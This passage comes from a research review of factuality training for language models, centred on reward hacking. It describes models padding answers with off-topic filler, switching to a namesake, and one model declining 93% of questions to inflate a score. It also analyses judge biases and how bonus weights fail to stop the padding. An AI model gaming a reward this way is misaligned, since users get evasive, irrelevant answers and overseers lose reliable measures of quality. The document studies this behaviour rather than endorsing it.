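Filler was common among the models that wrote long answers, with at least one filler claim in 178 to 223 of each model's 490 biographies. Xilun Chen and colleagues' training method gives the most obvious incentive to pad, yet the model trained with it produced padded biographies slightly less often than the others, in 178 of 490 cases (36%).

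The next table shows how many supported claims remained after Amatya and colleagues removed the irrelevant ones. FactAlign learns from labels that mark whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, and KnowRL uses a reward designed for short questions with known answers. FLAME is the preference-pair method by Lin and colleagues described earlier. The table omits FAITH, whose answers were only a few words long.

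| Training method | Biographies: supported claims | Share lost | General fact-seeking questions: supported claims | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 → 10.6 | 12% | 19.9 → 15.9 | 20% |
| FLAME | 10.6 → 9.7 | 8% | 18.2 → 14.5 | 20% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 → 10.4 | 11% | 18.1 → 14.4 | 20% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 → 10.0 | 12% | 20.8 → 16.9 | 19% |
| Xilun Chen and colleagues' method | 10.1 → 9.0 | 11% | 17.6 → 13.2 | 25% |

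On biographies, the model without factuality training padded its answers as much as any of the others. An ordinary chatbot already adds background that nobody asked for, and this earns it credit on a factuality score.

There is slight evidence of an effect on the general questions. A quarter of the supported claims from the model trained with Xilun Chen and colleagues' method were filler, compared with a fifth for the untrained model. The model in the table had a relevance term in its reward, but the share was similar, at 26%, in the first run, which lacked that term. However, the difference from the untrained model is less than one claim per answer, and it could have arisen during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues don't report filler for the fine-tuned model alone.

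Where the two annotators mentioned earlier agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the labels that marked a claim as irrelevant, so these figures probably overstate the amount of filler. This affects the absolute numbers more than the comparison between models, unless the labeller makes different mistakes with different models.

Amatya and colleagues also show that answers with more filler claims earned higher rewards on average, and they conclude that the model can exploit the reward in this way. The finding about rewards is close to true by definition, though it confirms with real answers that the incentive exists. To show that a model had responded to the incentive, they would need evidence that filler increased during training.

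There was little chance of seeing that here, because the reward hardly changed, and a model that hasn't learned to raise its reward can't have learned to do so by padding. Over five successive blocks of 80 training steps, the average reward in the first run was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9. The five off-topic answers described earlier came from this run, so they aren't evidence that the model learned to exploit the reward, and the untrained model might have written much the same.

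### Why the training had so little effect

The small effect was part of a wider pattern. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of five factuality methods, and none reproduced in full. When they compared all five on the same base model and the same tests, none was substantially better than no training.

The replications failed in different ways. The reproduced FLAME model became more factual, as published, but a judge preferred it much less often than the original paper had reported. FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point, but a retrained version got worse. KnowRL's released model raised its score on short factual questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain, but mainly because the score ignores refusals. It declined 93% of the 500 questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. FAITH achieved a small fraction of its published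 improvement.

For Xilun Chen and colleagues' method, the gap between the published and reproduced results was large, even though both used the same base model.

| Biographies | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Detail level | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |

The original result may still be right. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained each model only once. They also used LoRA, which uses less compute because it adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They say their run tests the effect of a tenth of the training budget, not the method itself.

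One result goes against the idea that this training encouraged padding. After irrelevant claims were removed, the model trained with this method scored slightly higher on biographies than the untrained model, with an F1@K of 0.342 against 0.325. The improvement was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

Xilun Chen and colleagues trained long enough to change their model's behaviour but didn't count irrelevant claims, while Amatya and colleagues counted them in models that had barely changed. Running Amatya and colleagues' filter on answers from the models Chen and colleagues trained without a relevance term would close much of this gap.

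### Larger and deployed models

The models in these experiments have 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The few studies of factuality training in larger open models report little about padding.

*Only Say What You Know* retrained the VeriScore baseline on five models with up to 14 billion parameters, adding explicit terms for detail and relevance. Llama-3.1-8B's "helpfulness" score rose from 67.7 to 80.6, but this score measures only recall, so filler claims would have raised it just as well as relevant ones.

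Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* that rewards based on FActScore consistently improved precision at the expense of recall in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models left out facts, which resembles the short-answer exploit more than padding. The paper's own method rewards a model for covering a checklist of verified facts prepared for each question.

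Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME with the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. After factuality training, it won only 37.7% of comparisons with a conventionally trained version, against 51.2% in the original paper. Correcting for length raised this to 38.6%, so shorter answers don't explain the low win rate. But Amatya and colleagues had to replace the unreleased reward models with others and use a newer judge, and they did not count filler at this size. In the 8-billion-parameter comparison, FLAME lost the smallest share of its biography claims to the relevance filter, which is a reason not to assume that padding caused the low win rate.

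No developer appears to have published a comparable experiment on a deployed commercial model.

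## Does comparing each answer with a reference model's answer solve the problem?

Xilun Chen and colleagues noticed the Leon Wildes answer early on and designed their reward to prevent answers like it. Besides precision and detail, the reward includes a bonus for any answer that a judge prefers to the untrained model's answer. In their experiments, the bonus brought the win rate back above 50% as long as the reward for detail stayed small. But a model that knows little can gain much more than the bonus by changing the subject, and a later attempt to measure the bonus's effect found none.

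### The full reward

For a well-formed answer, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W,

where W is 1 if the judge prefers the answer to the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The first two parts are the precision and detail terms described earlier. The third is the relevance term. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. If the model fails to put its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags, it receives −1, which is less than any well-formed answer can earn. The program scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

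For their main model, Xilun Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. An answer's reward can then range from 0 to just under 1.1. In an answer with 29 claims, winning the comparison adds as much reward as turning three unsupported claims into supported ones.

### How the judge reaches its verdict

The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it was before training. For each rollout, it receives the user's question and the new answer. It first writes its own answer, which serves as the reference. It then compares the two answers, explains its criteria, and picks the one that better follows the user's instructions and is of higher quality, without the option of declaring a tie.

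Xilun Chen and colleagues instruct the judge not to check facts and not to let length influence it. They exclude fact-checking because even the best language models are unreliable at assessing the factuality of long answers, and VeriScore already assesses it. A fluent but false answer can therefore win the comparison as easily as a true one, and only the precision term penalizes it.

The judge's instructions never mention relevance. In a summary for the ICML machine-learning conference, Xilun Chen and colleagues list "on-topic relevance" among the things the training grades, but the judge assesses overall quality. It would presumably treat a change of subject as a failure to follow instructions. But an answer can also win because it is better organized or sounds more confident, and the single verdict doesn't show why it won.

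The judge prompt for Arena-Hard, which *EnGRICH* (2026) reprints, is more explicit. It defines a relevant answer as one in which every part is closely connected to the question, and it requires the judge to correct factual mistakes. The Arena-Hard judge also begins by writing its own answer, but uses it only as a reference when comparing two others. In Xilun Chen and colleagues' version, the judge's own answer is one of the two being compared.

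### Why they chose a comparison, and this judge

The term was meant to catch any loss of quality relative to the untrained model, and comparing each new answer with that model's answer measures this directly. Using the same model as judge was convenient because a single prompt produces both the reference answer and the verdict, so Xilun Chen and colleagues did not have to run another copy of the model just to write reference answers. They acknowledge that this rules out a stronger judge, but they did not try one because the method worked reasonably well.

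Scoring each answer on its own might have been little use for training. When Xilun Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the helpfulness of their trained model's reasoning traces from 0 to 10, it gave the vast majority a 9 and the rest an 8. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question, so scores this uniform would be almost useless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in training an open-weight model. When answers were scored individually, the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Comparing each answer with a fixed "anchor" answer worked better.

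### Results with the relevance term

Xilun Chen and colleagues trained three models with the relevance term, changing only the weight on detail. The figures are averages over their six test sets.

| Detail weight λ | Relevance weight μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
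| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the first two settings had win rates of 43.5% and 36.9%, so the term seems to have added about 11 and 15 points. Each setting had only one run, but two gains of this size are unlikely to be chance. The term also lowered precision by 1.6 points in the first setting and 7.4 in the second, where the number of supported claims also fell. These drops would be expected if safe but unhelpful claims had been inflating both measures.

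The win rate fell below 50% again when the detail weight was 0.1. Xilun Chen and colleagues conclude that reward hacking had returned, though less severely than in the run on precision alone. The difference in severity is doubtful, because the two win rates, 45.7% and 43.5%, are too close to rank from single runs.

The weights help to explain why the exploit came back. When λ is 0.1, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds about 0.041 to the reward. The fall in the win rate from 54.4% to 45.7% reduces the reward by only 0.009, because each win is worth 0.1, so the gain is more than four times the loss. When λ is 0.01, the extra claims in the second row add only 0.001 and the lower win rate subtracts 0.003, so the reward falls overall. These figures are rough because they use the win rates from the final evaluation in place of the training judge's verdicts, which the paper does not report.

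Xilun Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a different and stronger judge, for the final evaluation to check that the model had not merely learned to score well with an 8-billion-parameter one. The result is reassuring on that point. But GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the same untrained model, so it measured nearly the same thing that training had rewarded. A win rate above 50% is therefore weaker evidence against reward hacking here than it would be for a model trained without the relevance term. No human readers checked the answers, and nobody counted the remaining filler claims.

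The average also hides one poor result. The next table compares the main model with the model fine-tuned on precise answers, which was its starting point for GRPO.

| Test set | Supported claims, untrained → main model | Win rate, fine-tuned → main model |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 36.8 → 37.2 | 55.7% → 65.2% |
| FAVA | 30.7 → 30.8 | 49.0% → 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 30.7 → 36.9 | 43.1% → 50.4% |
| Biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 56.5% → 59.8% |
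| FactBench-Hard | 28.3 → 34.3 | 47.0% → 52.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 7.8 → 20.2 | 54.9% → 47.1% |

On Factory-Hard, GRPO lowered the win rate even with the relevance term. The number of supported claims also grew most on this set, to more than two and a half times the untrained model's. Some padding may well have remained, since the untrained model had low precision on these questions and could raise its reward a lot by changing the subject. But its precision was almost as low on biographies, where the win rate rose, so low precision alone can't explain the result.

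### How large the bonus would have to be

A bonus of 0.1, the main model's μ, can be too small to offset the reward gained by changing the subject completely. In the earlier example of the garden designer, an honest attempt earned 0.41 and an essay on garden design earned 0.93. If the honest attempt wins its comparison and the essay loses, the honest attempt earns more only if μ exceeds the difference, 0.52.

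Rewarding detail widens the gap. With a detail weight of 0.1, the essay earns another 0.07 for having 26 supported claims instead of 12, so μ would have to exceed 0.59.

Even this assumes that the honest attempt always wins. At the start of training, it should win only about half the time, because the rollouts and the reference answers come from similar models. Its expected bonus is then μ/2, so even if the essay never wins, μ would have to exceed 1.04 for honest attempts to earn more than the essay on average.

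The table shows how GRPO would respond to different weights in the four-answer group from the earlier example, assuming that both honest attempts win their comparisons and the other two answers lose. Each entry is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward.

| Answer | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.6 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic (each of two) | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.47 |
| Off topic | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.19 | −0.01 |
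| Abstention | −0.44 | −0.49 | −0.74 | −0.94 |

With a weight μ of 0.1, training makes the honest attempts slightly more likely instead of slightly less, but it still favours the off-topic answer most. At 0.6, the honest attempts score higher than the off-topic answer, but training still encourages the off-topic answer because the abstention lowers the group's mean. The off-topic answer doesn't fall below the mean until μ reaches about 0.98. Raising μ also increases the penalty for admitting ignorance, since an abstention will usually lose to a confident answer.

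The real off-topic answers that Amatya and colleagues collected lead to the same conclusion. Losing the comparison would have lowered the reward for each of the five answers by only 0.1. A biography that won its comparison would need a factuality reward above 0.83 to get a higher total reward than the answer about garden designers, and above 0.57 to exceed the lowest-scoring of the five, the one about Kiri Te Kanawa. The untrained model's precision on biographies averaged 0.35.

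Such a small bonus could probably raise the win rate by 11 points because most of the choices in training were much closer than this one. Suppose the model makes 29 claims in answer to an ordinary question and 21 are supported, for a factuality reward of 0.70. Adding four safe but unhelpful claims raises this to 0.74. If the padding makes the answer lose a comparison it would otherwise have won, the model loses the 0.10 bonus, which is more than the 0.04 it gained. When the four rollouts have nearly equal precision, the bonus can decide which of them training reinforces.

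An answer with 12 supported claims out of 28 can make up for a lost bonus by adding six safe filler claims. An answer with 21 out of 29 needs fifteen to break even. If the factuality reward is already 0.9 or higher, no amount of filler is enough, because F/(T + 1) can never reach 1. The bonus therefore works best on subjects the model already answers accurately, where it gains least from adding off-topic claims.

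Xilun Chen and colleagues seem to have trained mostly on the easier kind of question. They had another language model generate the questions and instructed it to go beyond people and historical events to commonly known subjects. Their printed sample questions are about topics such as how credit-card interest works and how OLED displays differ from QLED ones, and none is about an obscure person. When Amatya and colleagues trained on these questions without the relevance term, the average reward was about 0.7. A bonus of 0.1 may have been enough for this training set and still be far too small for one full of obscure biographies. Xilun Chen and colleagues report no runs with a larger μ or on harder questions.

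### Training with and without the term

Amatya and colleagues tested the relevance term directly, though not by design. Their first run lacked the term. They then trained again with μ set to 0.1 and kept the data, the number of steps and everything else the same. The two models were almost alike.

Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the term. On biographies, precision was 36.0% without the term and 34.2% with it. On general fact-seeking questions, it was 63.1% without the term and 62.5% with it. The filter for irrelevant claims removed similar shares of both models' supported claims. On two tests with short questions, the models received the same grade on 80% of items (TruthfulQA) and 81% of items (SimpleQA), and no difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

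They also found that the judge preferred the second model's answers to the untrained model's in about a third of cases. The term therefore contributed about 0.03 to a mean reward near 0.3. That mean is probably for biographies, since rewards on the training questions were higher. The total reward still rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, as it had in the run without the term.

The term could still have affected training despite its small contribution, because its effect in GRPO depends on how much it varies between answers to the same question. If one answer in three gets a bonus of 0.1, the standard deviation of the bonus is about 0.05. Whether that is small depends on how much the factuality rewards of the four rollouts differ, which neither paper reports.

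The win rate of one third is also hard to interpret. It is well below the 54.4% in the original paper, but the judge there was GPT-4o, which may judge differently from the training judge. A fairer baseline would be the rate at which the training judge picks one untrained answer over another. If the judge favours its own writing, that rate could also be close to a third.

The main limitation is again the short training, which lasted 400 steps with LoRA, about a tenth of the original number of steps. There was also only one run with the term and one without. Since the factuality reward barely rose in the first run, there was hardly any reward hacking for a relevance term to prevent. The result shows the term makes little difference early in this kind of training. It doesn't contradict the much larger difference that Xilun Chen and colleagues saw after a full run.

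The experiment in *Only Say What You Know* doesn't settle the question either, because it included no run without the relevance term. Its version of the reward raised the average F1@K of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0 and made almost no difference to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

### When the reference answer is poor

The comparison can only hold answers to the reference model's standard, and that model also pads its answers, as Amatya and colleagues found when they counted filler. An answer with the same amount of padding has a fair chance of winning, so at best the bonus discourages padding beyond that amount.

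The reference model is ignorant of the same obscure subjects as the model in training. Asked for a biography, it will often write a page of specific and mostly false statements. Because the judge ignores factual accuracy, it may prefer this page to a short, honest answer, and the honest model then loses the bonus. To win it, the model would have to sound at least as well informed as the reference model's invented answer. The precision term discourages such invention, but the model can satisfy that term just as well by changing the subject as by admitting that it knows less.

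If the reference answer is instead only an apology for having no information about the person, the comparison could even favour padding. A judge choosing the more helpful answer might reasonably prefer an apology followed by a page about garden design to an apology alone. None of the five published examples shows this, and nobody has reported how often the reference model abstains when asked for a biography.

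A better reference answer would remove some of these problems. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a judge prompt that compares the model's answer with a high-quality reference answer, which need not come from the model being trained. But a small model might almost never win such a comparison. If it won one in twenty, all four rollouts would lose in 81% of groups, and the bonus would have no effect on the update from those groups. Li and colleagues don't use reference answers. They add a score from a preference model, which estimates how much people would like an answer, and subtract a penalty for excessive length. This method avoids errors caused by gaps in the reference model's knowledge, but it depends on whether the preference model gives irrelevant answers lower scores.

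### The order of the answers

Language models that compare two answers often favour the answer in one position, regardless of content. In Xilun Chen and colleagues' prompt, the new answer is always option A and the judge's own answer is always option B. The instructions warn the judge against bias towards either answer, but the warning may not remove this bias.

The usual remedy is to vary the order of the answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) judges every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and averages the results. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the judge sees the answers in random order or in both orders, and a tie counts as half a win for each. Neither method works when the prompt has the judge write option B itself. Xilun Chen and colleagues could have swapped the order if they had generated and stored one reference answer per question before training.

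In GRPO, however, a fixed order does less harm than in an ordinary evaluation. Beam keeps the order the same for all answers to a given question, so that any bias affects the whole group equally and cancels when the algorithm compares the answers. The same reasoning applies only partly to Xilun Chen and colleagues' prompt, where the order never changes, because the verdict is a simple yes or no. If the bias is so strong that all four rollouts win or all four lose, the reward no longer reflects the judge's real preferences.

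Having the judge write a new reference answer each time may be a bigger problem. Each of the four rollouts is compared with a different reference answer, so a mediocre rollout can win because its reference happened to be weak. The judge also reads the rollout before writing the reference. If the rollout drifts from a humorist called Shaolin to the Shaolin Temple, the reference might drift the same way, and the change of subject would then look normal to the judge. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but storing the reference answers in advance would prevent it.

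### After the model has overtaken the reference

An answer that is only slightly better than the reference earns the same 0.1 as one that is far better, so once a model wins easily, the relevance term does not reward further improvement. A model whose answers have become better organized or more detailed can also add some filler and earn the same 0.1, as long as its answers still win.

The comparison provides a useful signal less often as the model improves. If a model wins half its comparisons, all four rollouts receive the same verdict in about one group in eight, and the bonus cancels out. At a win rate of 90%, this happens in about two thirds of groups. Judging by its 54.4% win rate in the final evaluation, Xilun Chen and colleagues' main model was still far from 90%, so this weakness probably had little effect on their results. It would matter more in longer training.

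The Beam developers replaced the yes-or-no verdict with five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and mapped these to a scale from 0 to 1. This lets a judge distinguish a narrow win from a clear one, but a model can still exploit the reward. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, quality in an early version of the training peaked and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its judge. The developers also had to subtract a length penalty, because the judge tended to rate longer answers higher.

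Another option is to let the reference improve along with the model. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models for creative writing, argues that a fixed reference soon becomes too easy to beat. Its method picks one of the model's current answers at random and compares the rest of the group with it. This keeps the comparison close for creative writing, but it can fail to penalize off-topic padding. If most of the answers in a group have changed the subject, the reference probably has too, and the judge would be comparing two off-topic answers. A fixed reference avoids this problem because it doesn't change during training.

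## Would a judge, model or human, notice that an answer has changed the subject?

Judges can discourage off-topic padding only if they notice the change of subject and mark the answer down for it. Hardly anyone has tested directly whether they do. But researchers have studied many other things that sway judges, including length, tone and formatting, and several of those results are relevant to padding.

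### Training on a judge's rating alone

If a judge rated overall quality reliably, a designer could drop the factuality score and train on the judge's rating alone. Tong Chen and colleagues did this in the run mentioned earlier, where the only reward was a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10.

| Model | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% → 65.4% | 54.7 → 55.0 | 87.2 → 82.2 |
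| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% → 68.1% | 41.7 → 42.3 | 86.1 → 74.3 |

After this training, a larger share of the models' claims was false, but the AlpacaEval judge rated their answers about as highly as before. Both models also got worse at following the explicit instructions in IFEval, even though the training rewarded overall quality. The training questions probably contained few such instructions, so training would rarely have penalized a failure to follow them.

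In the example mentioned earlier, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1, which suggests why the false claims increased. Tong Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge's ratings depended more on full coverage than on accuracy. This is only one example, but it fits the training result.

A judge therefore can't replace a factuality score, though it might complement one. Suppose a designer divides the judge's rating by ten and adds it to F/(T + 1). In an answer with 29 claims, correcting one error would add 0.01 through the rating, if the example is typical, and 0.033 through the factuality term. The factuality term would provide most of the incentive to be accurate, but only the rating could reward relevance. If the judge rewards elaboration for its own sake, a true but irrelevant paragraph can raise both terms, and the combined score then encourages padding more than the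 factuality score alone would.

### Do judges like padding?

Early model judges had a reputation for favouring long answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested whether newer ones still do, using 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in a pair were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. GPT-4-Turbo then padded one of the two with redundant sentences. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed after padding than when a judge received the same prompt twice.

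| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 | 4 |
| Five models from 2026 | 0 to 3 | 10 to 19 |

A judge that favors padding will switch to a worse answer once it is padded, and one that penalizes padding will switch away from a padded better answer. In this test, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding and the 2026 models penalized it, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Padding hardly affected GPT-4o's choices. Xilun Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o for their final evaluation, so wordiness alone is unlikely to explain why it gave lower marks to their models trained without a relevance term.

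This is encouraging for anyone who wants a judge to catch filler. But GPT-4-Turbo was told to stay on topic and add nothing new, so the padding repeated what the answer had already stated. An off-topic fact is new information, and a judge that penalizes repetition might still reward it.

Cheaper judges may also be more tolerant of padding. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, and padding the better answer clearly biased only three of them. A typical decision model costs about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language-model judge, which would matter in training, where every rollout must be judged.

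Two other studies seem to contradict each other on whether judges favor longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), 21 models judged 2,391 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five of the same models compared 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long, and each pair deserved a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

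| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The studies measured different things. Pairs of ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so a judge that favors padding could still show a correlation near zero if the longer answers were otherwise slightly worse. Soumik's pairs keep the content roughly constant, so they are a better test for padding, although with 50 pairs the two small negative scores could easily be due to chance. The high score for Llama 3.3 70B is a reason to suspect that Xilun Chen and colleagues' training judge, a smaller model from the same family, also favors padding.

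The formatting column comes from pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown headings and lists. Two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. Tone can matter as much as formatting. When Lukassen and colleagues had one answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the 2026 judges changed 29% to 38% of their verdicts. A model in training could therefore use formatting and tone to make up for the score it loses by answering off topic.

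### What length-controlled win rates correct

Evaluators concerned that a judge favors longer answers often report a length-controlled win rate. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdicts from several factors, including the difference in length between the two answers. They then compute what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. AlpacaEval's main score is a length-controlled win rate.

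Tong Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's plain win rate was 59.4% before training with their all-or-nothing reward and 59.3% after. Its length-controlled win rate was 54.7% before and 53.9% after. Controlling for length lowered the before and after scores by about five points each and widened the gap between them only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.8 points.

The correction removes the average advantage that a model gets from writing more. The adjustment doesn't depend on what the extra text contains, so twenty more facts about the person in question and twenty about the person's profession receive the same adjustment if they are equally long. The correction also doesn't affect an off-topic answer of ordinary length. If the judge dislikes padding, the correction could even help padded answers. The fitted statistical model would then associate greater length with fewer wins, and setting the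 length difference to zero would cancel part of the penalty that the padding deserved.

### Comparing answers or scoring them one at a time

A judge that compares two answers is easier to distract than one that scores each answer alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used four open Llama and Qwen models to judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench, then had another model rewrite each losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preferred answer changed in about 35% of direct comparisons, compared with 9% when the judges scored the answers separately. The figures for wordiness alone were almost the same.

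Scoring answers separately is steadier than comparing them directly, partly because separate scores distinguish less between answers. When two answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, the judges in this study gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Ties were correct for those pairs, but they lose information when one answer is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. Direct comparison recovered some of the lost differences.

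Comparisons still suit GRPO better because tied scores give it no training signal, but the model can also learn whatever stylistic tricks the comparison rewards. None of these studies tested whether comparisons help a judge notice a change of subject. They should help when the other answer stays on topic, since an essay on garden design looks much odder beside a biography of Diego Suarez than alone.

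### Asking about relevance directly

The only direct test of relevance comes from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of long conversations. GPT-5 compared answers written from the full conversation with answers written from a shortened version, grading quality and staying on topic separately. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's judgments by hand and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

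GPT-5 could also distinguish relevance from correctness. It wrote that one answer "stays focused on the user's issue but misdiagnoses the root cause". This suggests that a strong judge can recognize a change of subject when its instructions ask about one. But the evidence is thin, because there was only one human checker and agreement was easy to reach if most pairs were equally on topic.

Evasive answers may be harder for a judge to catch. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about Korean law, a model judge agreed with human evaluators on 88.3% of answers. When it was too lenient, it was typically with a generic answer that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry. More often, the judge was too strict. It was given the official answer, and when that answer was short, it tended to penalize correct details that weren't in it. Using a reference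 answer this way would discourage useful detail as well as filler.

### Reward models and long answers

Developers often train on the output of a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is, instead of prompting a general-purpose model to judge. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models, along with general-purpose ones, on long answers to questions, chat requests and writing tasks. In most of the benchmark, a model picks the best of four answers, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. On mathematical problems, it picks the better of two.

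A classifier with only 3 billion parameters, which outputs a number without writing an explanation, had the best overall score, 74.9%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same, and GPT-4o reached 60.9%. When the general-purpose models rated each answer separately instead of choosing among them, GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and GPT-4o fell to 41.1%, largely because the benchmark counts a tie as an error. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

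A high score here doesn't show that a reward model would catch padding. Outside mathematics, the labels come from GPT-4o's ratings, checked by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the benchmark measures agreement with other model judges. The preferred answers are also longer, by 44% on average in the question-answering part. Huang and colleagues point out that a long answer often contains more useful information, but a reward model that simply gave longer answers higher scores would also do better on the benchmark.

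Huang and colleagues also planted false or harmful statements in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments), about one per thousand tokens. GPT-4o found them less reliably as the answers grew longer, and it did worst with statements in the middle. A classifier was less affected by length, but it was most accurate when the planted statement came near the end. If this carries over to filler, GPT-4o would be most likely to miss a digression in the middle of an answer. But a digression usually runs to several sentences, which should make it easier to spot than one false statement. The biographies in the factuality experiments were also much shorter, at around 270 words for the untrained Llama model.

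### When people miss a dodged question

Politicians often answer a different question from the one they were asked, and Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, studied when listeners notice. In their first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The moderator asked one speaker about health care in some viewers' clips and about illegal drug use in others', but the speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. Viewers then picked the question they thought the speaker had been asked from four options. The last row comes from a later experiment with the same clips and 288 new viewers.

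| Question asked, and what viewers were told or shown | Viewers who recalled the question |
|---|---|
| Health care, no special instructions | 88% |
| Illegal drugs, no special instructions | 39% |
| Illegal drugs, told to consider whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| Illegal drugs, told to watch whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Illegal drugs, question kept on the screen | 88% |

Across the first experiment, 40% of the viewers who had heard the question about drugs believed that it had been about health care. Rogers and Norton argue that this happens because listeners' attention is mostly on deciding what they think of the speaker, and they assume that the answer is relevant unless something draws their attention to a mismatch.

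People are more likely to notice that an answer has changed the subject when the new subject is further from the question. In an audio experiment with 243 people, 54% recalled a question about drugs that received an answer about health care, while 70% recalled a question about the War on Terror that received the same answer. Only the more obvious dodge hurt the speaker. On a scale from 1 to 6, listeners rated him 3.46 on average when he answered the right question, 3.28 when he answered a related one and 2.75 when he answered an unrelated one. In another experiment, he scored higher for a fluent answer to the wrong question (3.24) than for a halting answer to the right one (2.78).

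The exact percentages are unstable, since recall of the question after the related dodge was 39% in two experiments and 67% in a third that used the same clips. Recall is also an indirect measure, because a listener who remembers the question may still not have noticed or minded that the speaker avoided it.

Much of the effect should disappear in writing. A chatbot user typed the question, wants the information, and can usually see the question above the answer, so the on-screen condition is the closest match. Rogers and Norton also gave 48 people the speaker's answer in writing and asked which of the four questions it fitted best, and 94% chose health care. The mismatch was plain to readers who had been asked to match the answer to a question. Model judges always have the question in their prompt, so they are also unlikely to fail by losing track of it.

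The effect of similarity probably does carry over, since a reader in a hurry may also assume that an answer on a neighbouring topic is relevant. The preference for fluency may carry over too, because an honest biography of an obscure person tends to be short and full of gaps, like the halting answer, while general facts about a profession read smoothly. Paid annotators fall between the listener and the user, since they can see the question but didn't ask it and don't need the answer.

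### Which changes of subject are hard to catch

An announced change should be the easiest to catch, because the answer includes a statement that the model has no information about the person and is offering something else. The five off-topic answers that Amatya and colleagues printed all announced the change and all lost their comparisons. This is weak evidence, because if two thirds of all answers lose, as in their later run, five answers would all lose 13% of the time by chance. A judge that catches the change may still prefer the digression to a bare apology. A switch to a wholly unrelated subject should also be easy to catch, even without an announcement.

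An unannounced switch to a namesake, as with the two Dick Hanleys, is much harder to notice. Rereading the answer doesn't help, because the judge has to know something about the right person. Most judges in these studies had no search tool, and the user may have asked because they didn't know the person either. Judges are also least likely to know about obscure people, for whom the switch raises the reward most.

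Gradual drift is hard to judge for a different reason. A biography of the artist Kubota Beisen can reasonably include a few sentences on Japanese art of the period. If these grow into several paragraphs, each sentence still follows naturally from the one before, and there is no clear point where context becomes filler. Even a judge that notices the drift gives only one verdict on the whole answer. If 22 claims are about the artist and 6 are not, the answer may still deserve to win, and the 6 filler claims then get the same reward as the other 22.

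## Can a factuality metric count only the claims that answer the question?

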